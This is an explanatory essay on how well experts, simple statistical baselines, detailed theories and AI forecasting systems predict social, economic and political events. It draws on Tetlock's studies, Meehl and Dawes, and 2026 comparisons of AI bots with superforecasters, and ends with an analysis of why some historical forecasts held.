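In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy. He concluded that the study showed overconfidence only on subjects where experts disagree, and did not undermine experts' core findings. In a 2007 post, he added that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". His reason was that the chimp, which stood for random guessing, chose among only three sensible answers, so it could never predict that the economy would grow a millionfold.

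Caplan is right that the comparison with chance depends on the questions. If half the questions had been as easy as whether France would invade Spain, the experts would have beaten chance by a wide margin. But a rule that assumed no change would also have answered those questions correctly, so including them would have done little to help experts against the better simple rules. His objection also doesn't explain why hedgehogs did worse than foxes. Famous theory-driven forecasts are mostly about matters on which experts disagree, so Tetlock's choice of harder questions makes the study more relevant to them.

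A better defence of the experts is that they answered a questionnaire anonymously, with little at stake. As Collins suggests, they probably gave many of their answers without much thought. An economist who spent a month on one forecast might do better, though it is still surprising that specialists had so little advantage in their own fields.

### Bold calls and Cochrane's defence of hedgehogs

Long Now (2007), a summary of a talk by Tetlock, credits hedgehogs with foreseeing civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. They also wrongly forecast a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing countries. People who look back for someone who foresaw a surprising event will probably find a hedgehog, just as those looking back at the Soviet collapse found Todd and the sociologist Collins.

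Gardner and Tetlock consider this the most plausible defence of hedgehogs, but say it is a value judgment whether the hits justify the false alarms. If someone warns of twenty disasters and two occur, the warnings are still worth heeding when preparing for a disaster costs less than a tenth of the damage it would prevent. But they are a poor basis for assuming that any particular disaster will happen.

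In the 2011 exchange on Cato Unbound, a website run by a libertarian research institute, the economist John Cochrane agreed that economists can't forecast recessions or share prices well, but pointed out that economic theory itself often implies this. If everyone knew that a bank run would happen tomorrow, it would happen today. In his view, economists mainly try to make conditional predictions, such as what will happen if a government raises taxes or the minimum wage, and they do this best by applying a few simple principles and ignoring distracting details. He cited Friedman as a hedgehog who had relied on "simple, compelling logic" and been right about inflation and unemployment.

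Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that conditional forecasts are very hard to score, because governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind. If the forecast fails, the forecaster can say its condition was not met. Gardner and Tetlock also doubted that hedgehogs would do better on such questions. They had found no evidence that experts are better or worse at predicting policies than at predicting the consequences of policies, and people tend to exaggerate the probability of several events happening together.

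Neither of these reasons answers Cochrane directly. A conditional prediction doesn't require the forecaster to estimate whether the condition will hold, so an economist may be able to predict what a tax will do without being good at predicting whether a government will introduce it. But Cochrane chose an example he already knew had succeeded. Samuelson's 1943 warning of mass unemployment was also a conditional prediction from a simple theory, and it was wrong even though its conditions were largely met. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the exchange, suggested collecting many conditional forecasts and scoring only those whose conditions came true. This would test Cochrane's claim, but it would require even more forecasts than Tetlock had gathered.

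### A way of thinking is not a theory

Tetlock's scale measures how a person reasons, not whether the person's theory is good. A libertarian and a Marxist could both be hedgehogs. If they made opposite forecasts, at most one could be right, so the average for hedgehogs was bound to include many mistakes. Someone who applied the efficient market hypothesis to every question about fund managers would look like a hedgehog and would have an excellent record.

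According to Collins, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs with different big ideas made large errors in different directions, many of which cancelled out. Their theories therefore seem to have contained useful information, but someone who listened to only one hedgehog could not easily have known which errors to expect.

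Bueno de Mesquita said in the same exchange that his method combines both styles, because he collects facts from many specialists, as a fox would, and runs them through one model, as a hedgehog would. Gardner and Tetlock asked whether the method could beat the average forecast of the same specialists, which is a much harder test than beating them one at a time.

The study therefore gives a reason to distrust people who apply one theory to everything with great confidence. It doesn't show how often forecasts from a well-tested theory come true, because Tetlock did not sort the forecasts by the theory behind them.

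### What the Good Judgment Project changed

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament for five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They put some volunteers in teams and had others work alone. They also trained some volunteers to look for comparable past cases and to average several estimates. Each year they put the most accurate 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters kept doing well in later years, which suggests that their success was partly skill.

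The project also improved forecasts by combining them. Suppose three advisers start from even odds and each conclude, from independent evidence, that an event has a 70% chance. Their combined evidence gives odds of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The project's statisticians therefore often moved the average forecast closer to 0 or 100%. They also gave more weight to people with good records.

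This made Tetlock more optimistic than he had been in 2005, since it showed that researchers can identify good forecasters and train people to improve. But some accounts exaggerate the results, often by saying that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the evidence, found that this figure compares the project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market in which analysts traded. That method included forecasts from people who weren't superforecasters. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts, so much of the advantage probably came from how the project combined the forecasts.

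The tournament also has limited relevance to theory-driven forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that its questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away. Someone who can judge well whether a ceasefire will last for six months may have no special ability to judge whether capitalism will survive the century.

### Forecasts over 25 years

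Some hedgehogs had complained that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period for the trends they believed in to become visible. He had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Both groups judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged which countries' borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores, for which lower is better.

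| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Always giving the overall frequency | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |

Both groups' forecasts were more accurate than predictions based on the overall frequency, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Specialists were clearly better than the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't simply predicting more often that countries would get nuclear weapons. Specialists exaggerated the danger in their own subject less than the others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate it.

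A specialist in nuclear weapons can find out which countries have reactors, enrichment plants and a reason to want a bomb, all of which change slowly. Wars and secessions may depend more on sudden decisions. This would explain the difference, but the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, and only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters also had only about a minute for each country.

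The study doesn't settle the hedgehogs' complaint, because it didn't measure who was a hedgehog. It did ask the 1997 group a theoretical question: whether nuclear deterrence is fragile or robust. Those who thought it robust gave lower probabilities of nuclear war and scored better, since none had occurred by 2022. This is weak evidence that they were right about deterrence, because it rests on a single outcome. Nuclear specialists also gave lower probabilities of war than the others. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, their average score would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-specialists.

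## Simple statistical models against experts and detailed theories

In Tetlock's study, autoregressive models forecast better than any group of experts. Decades earlier, psychologists had found a similar pattern in parole decisions, psychiatric diagnoses and university admissions, where simple formulas usually matched or beat trained professionals. Economists later found that forecasts from some of their best-known theories were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Detailed models and theories have sometimes produced better forecasts than simple methods, and one of the clearest examples involved a railway that had not yet opened.

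### Formulas against professionals

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist and therapist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person, such as test scores and a case history. In clinical prediction a professional uses judgement, and in statistical prediction a formula or table gives the answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole and which students would do well. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

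By the 1990s researchers had made 136 such comparisons. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* concluded that formulas were "almost invariably equal to or superior to" clinical judgement. In many of the comparisons, the two were about equally accurate. A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16%. A later preface to Meehl's book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the professionals' share at no more than 5%, which is slightly too low. More experienced professionals did not do noticeably better against the formulas.

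### Why crude weights are good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. He and Bernard Corrigan drew weights at random, requiring only that each factor count in the right direction, so that, for example, better test scores always helped an applicant. They also tried equal weights. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

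| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Part of the explanation is consistency. An admissions officer may judge the same file differently from one day to the next, but a formula gives the same answer every time. In one study, researchers fitted a formula to each of 29 psychologists' past judgements, and 26 of the formulas predicted diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on.

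The exact weights also matter less than people expect. If X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, and X + Y has a correlation of 0.95 with either. Equal weights therefore lose little accuracy even when the ideal weights are two to one. Estimating the weights from a small sample can reduce accuracy more, because regression also fits chance patterns in that sample. Dawes thought researchers needed 15 or 20 cases per factor before estimated weights beat equal ones. The first three rows of the table fit this view. Regression predicted better than equal weights with 861 patients and 11 test scores, and worse with 90 students and 10 factors.

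Experts still had to choose the factors and know whether each one raised or lowered the outcome. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the 193 patients survived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. Dawes concluded that people are good at identifying the relevant information but combine it poorly.

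His best-known formula subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happily married couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, the economist Harford (2026) warns researchers to ask about happiness before the counting starts, because one woman decided to divorce after seeing her totals. The samples were small, and even the better formulas in this literature leave most of the variation unexplained, since a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only 23% of it.

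### Exchange rates, inflation and share prices

In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested three leading theories of exchange rates against a forecast of no change. The theories explain the rate by the two countries' money supplies, incomes and interest rates, and one of them adds trade balances. Meese and Rogoff estimated the theories on data from 1973 onwards, then forecast the dollar's value against the pound, the mark and the yen up to 1981. They used the actual future values of money, income and interest rates, so they didn't have to forecast those too. None of the theories consistently beat the no-change forecast. For the pound a year ahead, the typical error was about 10% for the no-change forecast and 14% for the theories.

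Cochrane's argument that economists' business is conditional prediction does not defend these theories. Charles Engel and Kenneth West offered a better defence in 2005. An exchange rate, like a share price, already reflects what traders expect, and they showed that under plausible assumptions the standard theories themselves imply that its changes are almost unpredictable. The theories could then be true and still useless for forecasting. Some researchers did report more success. Nelson Mark found in 1995 that theory helped forecast exchange rates three or four years ahead, though others found this result fragile. In 2009 Tanya Molodtsova and David Papell used models of how central banks set interest rates and found some predictability a month ahead for 11 of 12 currencies. But their statistical test is for whether a model contains useful information, and a model can pass it while making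 larger errors than the no-change rule.

In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian tested Phillips-curve models against a simple baseline, which assumed that inflation over the next twelve months would equal inflation over the last twelve. For the years after 1984, they found that neither these models nor the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts beat this baseline, and that the forecasts were about as good as a coin toss at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall. James Stock and Mark Watson later found that Phillips-curve forecasts did beat simple rules when unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points from its natural rate. This fits the theory, which predicts little change in inflation when unemployment is close to that rate. In 2021 Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues beat the usual baselines for American inflation with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many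 decision trees. Their models used over a hundred economic series and no particular theory of inflation.

For share prices, the baseline is the average amount by which shares have outperformed safe government debt. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch reported in 2008 that most published predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, would have forecast worse than this average, and that several owed their apparent success to the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied that the predictors improve if economists add elementary theory, such as never forecasting that shares will earn less than safe debt. The gains were small but large enough for an investor to profit from. When Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov rechecked 46 predictors with data up to 2021, the evidence no longer supported most of them, but a handful still worked.

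### Predicting lives, societies and experiments

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether more data would improve predictions. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families from a long-running American study of children born around 2000, covering birth to age nine. For half the families, the researchers also saw six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, and they had to predict these outcomes for the rest. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results for 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables did almost as well. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something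 close to it, measured at age nine.

The surveys may have missed something important, or chance may play a large part in children's lives. Martin and colleagues found a similar limit with much richer data. Their best model of how far messages spread on Twitter explained less than half the variation, even though it included how well identical content had done before. They also distinguish predicting that something will succeed because of its qualities from predicting that it will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today. Predictions from current success are usually more accurate, but they can't help a film studio decide what film to make. Similarly, a no-change baseline can't help a government choose a policy.

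In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Collaborative showed teams of social scientists historical trends in American life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and other measures, and asked them to predict the monthly figures for a year. In the first round, 86 teams made 359 forecasts, and six months later 120 teams made 546. On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than simple rules, such as the historical mean or no change, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they used simpler models, based their forecasts on past data and had expertise in the subject. Tetlock, by contrast, found that specialists had little advantage in their own fields.

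Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared 640 professionals with baselines in five earlier studies.

| What they predicted | Forecasters | Average forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of 53 schemes on weekly gym visits | 90 practitioners | +2.5 | about +0.2 |
| Effect of 22 text-message schemes on flu vaccinations, per 100 people | 24 academics | +4.5 | +2.1 |
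| Effect of "nudges" in trials by two American nudge units, in percentage points | 237 behavioural scientists | +5.0 | +1.6 |
| Effect of paying two weeks late on points scored in a typing task | 213 economists | −71 | −25 |
| Share of published psychology findings that would replicate | 76 psychologists | 54% | 32% |

For the first three studies, a baseline prediction of no effect was significantly more accurate than the experts. For the typing task, Bowen ignored psychology and drew straight lines between the results for three rates of pay. These predictions were about as accurate as the economists'. The psychologists' average Brier score was 0.31, the same as the score for assuming that every published finding is false and worse than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

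The winning baseline in the flu study was wrong, since the messages did raise vaccination rates. It won partly because the experts disagreed so much. Their individual squared errors averaged 64, compared with 4.8 for the baseline, but averaging their forecasts would have reduced the squared error to perhaps 6 or 7. Averaging would have improved the gym forecasts only a little, because most of their error came from shared optimism. Bowen acknowledges that scientists tend to study questions without obvious answers, so these tasks were probably harder than most.

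### Where machine learning has beaten simple rules

Complicated models have improved relative to simple ones where forecasters have plenty of repetitive data. In the M4 competition of 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with a traditional smoothing formula and was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark. The six entries that used machine learning alone were all less accurate than the benchmark. Two years later, in the M5 competition on Walmart's daily sales, machine-learning methods took the top places. The winner beat the best benchmark by about 22%, though only about 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat it.

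The evidence on war is more mixed. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh found that the topics in newspaper articles help predict violence in countries that have recently been peaceful, where there is little recent violence to base a forecast on. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan re-examined published claims that machine learning predicts civil war far better than older regressions. The original researchers had accidentally let their models learn from the data used to test them, and the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this.

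### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems that read the news and estimate probabilities have caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten leading bots with ten professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The table gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the humans did better. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026).

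| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Individual humans kept a slight edge in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In August 2026 the forecaster de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his view of a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans (*Tetlock Among the Machines*).

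A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would match them in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably done so. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters made their predictions only once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute has planned a new round of human forecasts.

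About half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar platforms. Forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which makes it a natural baseline. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than this price, and that none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The best AI system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 with it, whereas copying the price would have scored about 71.

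These questions also resolve within months, and few require a general theory. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists abilities that researchers have yet to test properly, including conditional forecasting, such as predicting how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

### When a baseline must fail

Someone who always forecasts no change will miss every change, and someone who always extends the trend will miss every turning point. In the early 1970s, San Francisco was about to open a new railway called BART, and nobody had data on how many commuters would use it. The economist Daniel McFadden surveyed 771 commuters in 1972 and estimated how they weighed cost, travel time and waiting when choosing between cars and buses. In his model, each way of travelling has a score, V, which falls as it becomes slower or more expensive. The chance that a commuter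 takes the train is then:

e^V(train) ÷ (e^V(car) + e^V(bus) + e^V(train))

If a commuter's scores are 0 for the car and −1.5 for the bus, the chances of choosing them are 82% and 18%. If a train with a score of −2 then opens, it gets 10%, leaving 74% for the car and 16% for the bus. The simple formula takes the same proportion from each existing option, which is a weakness because a train might draw a larger share of bus riders than of drivers.

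McFadden's team forecast that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, and 6.2% did. The official forecast was 15%, and a forecast of no change would have been zero. McFadden later said his team had been lucky to come so close, given their margin of error. The theory still had an advantage, because it let them estimate demand for a new option from people's choices between cars and buses.

A baseline can also look better than it is if researchers test it in a calm period. If inflation moves by one percentage point in each of nine years and by eight points in the tenth, the tenth year accounts for 88% of the no-change rule's total squared error. Atkeson and Ohanian's test began in 1984, after the large swings in American inflation had ended.

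Forecasters who expect slow change can also underestimate how fast things will move. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which is usually good advice. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The experts' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

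Meehl recognised this limit in 1954. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But experts tend to see too many exceptions of this kind. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula whenever they see an exception usually end up less accurate than if they had followed it every time.

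## What separated the forecasts that held from those that failed

Detailed theories sometimes beat simple rules, as McFadden's did when he predicted how many commuters would use San Francisco's new railway. The table compares 15 forecasts from the eight historical cases. It gives a rough count of each forecast's main auxiliary assumptions, since one premise can often be split into two. An accounting constraint is a relationship that holds whatever people do, such as the rule that total income equals total spending.

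| Forecast | Conditional? | Dated? | Auxiliary assumptions | Accounting constraint? | Could people respond? | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus, 1798: the poor never become much better off | No | Open | 3 | Partly | Yes | Indefinite | Failed |
| Marx, 1848–67: workers overthrow capitalism where it is most advanced | No | Open | 4 | No | Yes | Indefinite | Has not happened |
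| Marx, 1867: large firms come to own most capital | No | Open | 2 | No | Yes | Decades | Held |
| Samuelson, 1943: mass unemployment if the war ends soon and the government demobilises fast | Yes | Roughly | 2 | Partly | Yes | A year or two | Failed |
| Hagen, 1945: eight million unemployed by early 1946 | No | Dated | 5 | Partly | Yes | Under a year | Failed |
| Bergson and others, 1960s: Soviet growth slows unless productivity recovers | Yes | Open | 2 | Partly | Yes | 10–20 years | Held |
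| Friedman and Phelps, 1967: inflation keeps rising if unemployment stays too low | Yes | Roughly | 2 | No | Yes | 2–20 years | Held |
| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | No | Dated | 4 | Partly | Yes | 2–12 years | Failed |
| Berger, 1968: believers survive only in small sects | No | Dated | 2 | No | Yes | About 30 years | Failed |
| Efficient-market theorists, 1970: professional funds trail index funds on average | No | Any long period | 2 | Largely | Hardly | A decade or more | Held, best for large US companies |
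| Collins, 1980: the Soviet empire breaks up | No | Dated | 3 | No | Yes | 30–50 years | Held, after 11 |
| US intelligence agencies, 1985: the Kremlin keeps control | No | Partly | 2 | No | Yes | 5 years and beyond | Failed |
| Mearsheimer, 1990: Europe becomes more warlike if the superpowers leave | Yes | Dated | 3 | No | Yes | 45 years | Condition not met |
| Mearsheimer, 1993: Russia and Ukraine become rivals | No | Open | 2 | No | Yes | Decades | Held |
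| Rowen, 1996: China becomes a democracy | No | Dated | 2 | No | Yes | About 20 years | Failed |

People could respond to nearly all of these forecasts, so the mere possibility of a response can't explain why some held and others failed.

### Conditions, dates and assumptions

Popper's argument suggests that conditional forecasts should do better than unconditional ones. In *Revisiting Popper* (Understanding Society, 2009), the philosopher Daniel Little thinks Popper misread Marx, who drew on history and the study of institutions as well as economic theory. But he agrees that sociology and economics can't supply general theories that predict large historical changes. Friedman and Phelps's success fits Popper's argument, since they said only what would happen if governments kept unemployment too low. Samuelson's warning doesn't fit, because its conditions were largely met and mass unemployment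 still didn't follow. Neither does Marx's forecast about large firms, which held even though it had no stated condition. A forecaster who states a condition doesn't have to predict whether it will be met, but the theory can still be wrong about what follows.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Hagen was badly wrong within nine months, while Collins correctly predicted an event he thought was decades away, though he got the date wrong, an error Kuran's model helps explain. The fund forecast becomes more reliable over longer periods because fees accumulate while luck tends to average out.

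The successful forecasts in the table needed at most three auxiliary assumptions, while the failed forecasts by Ehrlich and Hagen needed four or five. But Berger's forecast needed only about two and still failed, because he wrongly assumed that most people who have to choose a religion will give it up. The number of assumptions matters less than the chance that all of them are true. If they are independent, five assumptions that are each 95% likely are all true 77% of the time, while two that are each 50% likely are both true 25% of the time. McFadden's railway forecast required many assumptions about fares, timetables and how commuters value their time, yet it was almost exactly right.

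### Conservation laws and accounting rules

Jensen points out that social scientists lack the conservation laws that make many forecasts in physics and chemistry reliable. This explains why a social theory that fits one period may not fit the next. He concludes that social scientists have no theory of change comparable to Newton's second law, and can't credibly predict much beyond tomorrow being like today. That is too pessimistic, since Bergson and Friedman both predicted changes correctly.

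An accounting rule strongly supports a forecast only when it leaves little room for the forecast quantity to vary. The fund forecast relied heavily on Sharpe's arithmetic. Hagen's forecast also obeyed an accounting rule, that total output equals what consumers, businesses, governments and foreigners spend on it. His figures added up, but he still underestimated output by about $22 billion a year because the rule doesn't determine how much consumers will spend. Ehrlich got the arithmetic of births and deaths roughly right, but his forecast of famine failed. Friedman and Phelps succeeded without an accounting constraint.

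### Forecasts that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton discussed self-defeating predictions in a 1936 essay on the unintended results of deliberate action. His example was Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and the masses more miserable. Merton argued that socialist agitators made workers aware of how weak they were when they bargained alone, so workers organised to bargain together, which slowed or even stopped the trend Marx had predicted.

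Merton's explanation probably accounts for only part of Marx's error. British real wages were already rising when *Capital* appeared, and workers had formed unions before most of them could have heard of Marx. Unions may have done more to raise wages later in the century.

Forecasts can help make themselves come true. People who expect a revolution, for example, may organise one. This complicates the view of the Polish philosopher Adam Schaff, described in Jordan's study of Marxism, that successful predictions confirm Marx's theory of history. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that because predictions can influence events, a false one can appear confirmed and a correct one refuted. Friedman thought natural scientists faced a similar limit. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), he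 compared self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued that such reactions make correct public forecasts of the economy impossible. If a forecaster corrects a forecast to allow for people's reaction, people will react to the corrected forecast too, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast of the price of wheat, and a higher forecast leads farmers to plant more, which lowers the price:

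price = 150 − 0.5 × forecast

If the ministry forecasts 150, the price will be 75. If it then forecasts 75, the price will be 112.5. But if it forecasts 100, the price will be 100, so the forecast comes true even though farmers react to it.

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one correct forecast exists whenever the outcome has fixed limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about elections the same year, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the argument in *Performative Prediction* (2023). If a pollster forecasts a party's share of the vote, the actual share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. If the actual share changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0 to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

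In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) explained to a philosopher who had misread their proof that the forecaster doesn't have to reach the right number by repeated correction. If farmers reacted four times as strongly, the price might be 300 − 2 × forecast, and a forecast of 100 would be correct. But a ministry that began with 110 and used each resulting price as its next forecast would go to 80, then 140, then 20, moving further from 100 each time.

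The proof fails if people react abruptly to a forecast. Suppose a government sends food aid only when experts forecast at least a million famine deaths. With aid, 100,000 people die, and without it, five million do. A forecast of a million or more is too high, and any lower forecast is too low, so no published number can be right. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think the assumption of smooth reactions is so unrealistic that the result rarely applies. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), the economist J. S. Jordan found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow range of data.

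Even when a correct forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that they would have to know exactly how people will react, including how much people will believe them. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty was making a correct private prediction, one that the public doesn't hear and so can't react to. Palacio-Vera finds an exception when people want to do what everyone else does, as in a bank run. If everyone believes the forecaster, a public prediction of a run can come true even though a private one would have been wrong.

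Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, extended the result to abrupt reactions by letting the forecaster choose among forecasts at random. An algorithm can learn from repeated reactions to make forecasts that are correct on average, but those forecasts may not be very useful. Suppose the chance of a bank run always equals the chance a trusted forecaster announces. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which banks will fail, while one who always says 0% is also calibrated and prevents every run. Perdomo's method also needs many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, which don't exist for an event like the fall of capitalism.

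These theoretical difficulties explain few of the failures in the table. Ehrlich's warning came too late to have caused the green revolution, and The Conversation's *A long fuse* describes his book's impact as fleeting and perhaps harmful to the population movement. Reactions also do not always spoil a forecast. Many savers reacted to the evidence on fund managers by moving to index funds, and most active funds continued to trail. Friedman and Phelps succeeded because they predicted how people would react to a policy, a point that Lucas later generalised.

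### Whether the mechanism dominates

Most of the failed forecasts relied on a real mechanism. Extra workers on a fixed amount of land produced less than earlier ones, but technical progress more than made up for it. Machines displaced workers, but growing industries hired others. Cuts in military spending eliminated jobs in 1945, but households and businesses spent far more than Hagen expected. In each case the forecaster underestimated what was working against the mechanism.

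The social theorist Jon Elster described a mechanism as a common causal pattern that lets us explain events but not predict them. *Mechanistic Explanation in Social Contexts* (Persson, 2012) discusses one of Elster's examples. Training makes swimmers more skilled, which reduces their risk of drowning, but it also makes them more confident, which may lead them to swim in more dangerous places. We can't tell whether training makes swimmers safer unless we know which effect is larger. In other cases, we don't know which mechanism will operate. Some children of alcoholics start drinking heavily, and others avoid alcohol because of what they saw at home.

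The balance can also differ from place to place. Strevens (2012) notes in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* that inflation usually, but not always, rises when a government prints money to pay its debts. Persson cites a 1982 study that found that growth in the money supply and a few related factors explained prices well in Sri Lanka but very badly in South Korea. He argues that researchers can learn enough about one place to make predictions there without discovering a law that holds elsewhere.

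A model can fit past data well even if its mechanism isn't the main cause. Jensen discusses a model by Rémi Louf and Marc Barthélemy that uses traffic congestion alone to explain why larger cities have more centres of employment. It fits data on about 9,000 American cities. But firms also gather near one another to trade goods and information, and shops gather to attract customers. Jensen argues that several simple models with different mechanisms could fit such noisy data equally well. Causes may also have an effect only in combination. In his example, a firm's new technology and stagnant wages may together start a strike, though neither would alone.

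The strength of opposing forces seems to explain more cases than any other factor. Bergson and the CIA could estimate how much a slowdown in productivity growth would reduce Soviet economic growth. Friedman and Phelps argued that the force opposing their forecast would weaken over time because workers would not keep misjudging inflation. Malthus, Marx and Ehrlich had no comparable reason to expect the forces opposing their forecasts to stay weak.

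Even careful estimates can be wrong, as the CIA's 1977 forecast of Soviet oil production was. Mearsheimer was right about Russia and Ukraine without estimating how strongly geography pushes neighbours towards conflict.

### The limits of famous cases

Judging theorists by their famous forecasts can badly distort their apparent success rate. Suppose theorists make 1,000 forecasts and 600 come true, but later writers remember one in ten failures and only one in fifty successes. Those writers will remember 40 failures and 12 successes, and may conclude that theorists are right 23% of the time instead of 60%. If people instead remember surprising successes and forget false alarms, they can overestimate the success rate.

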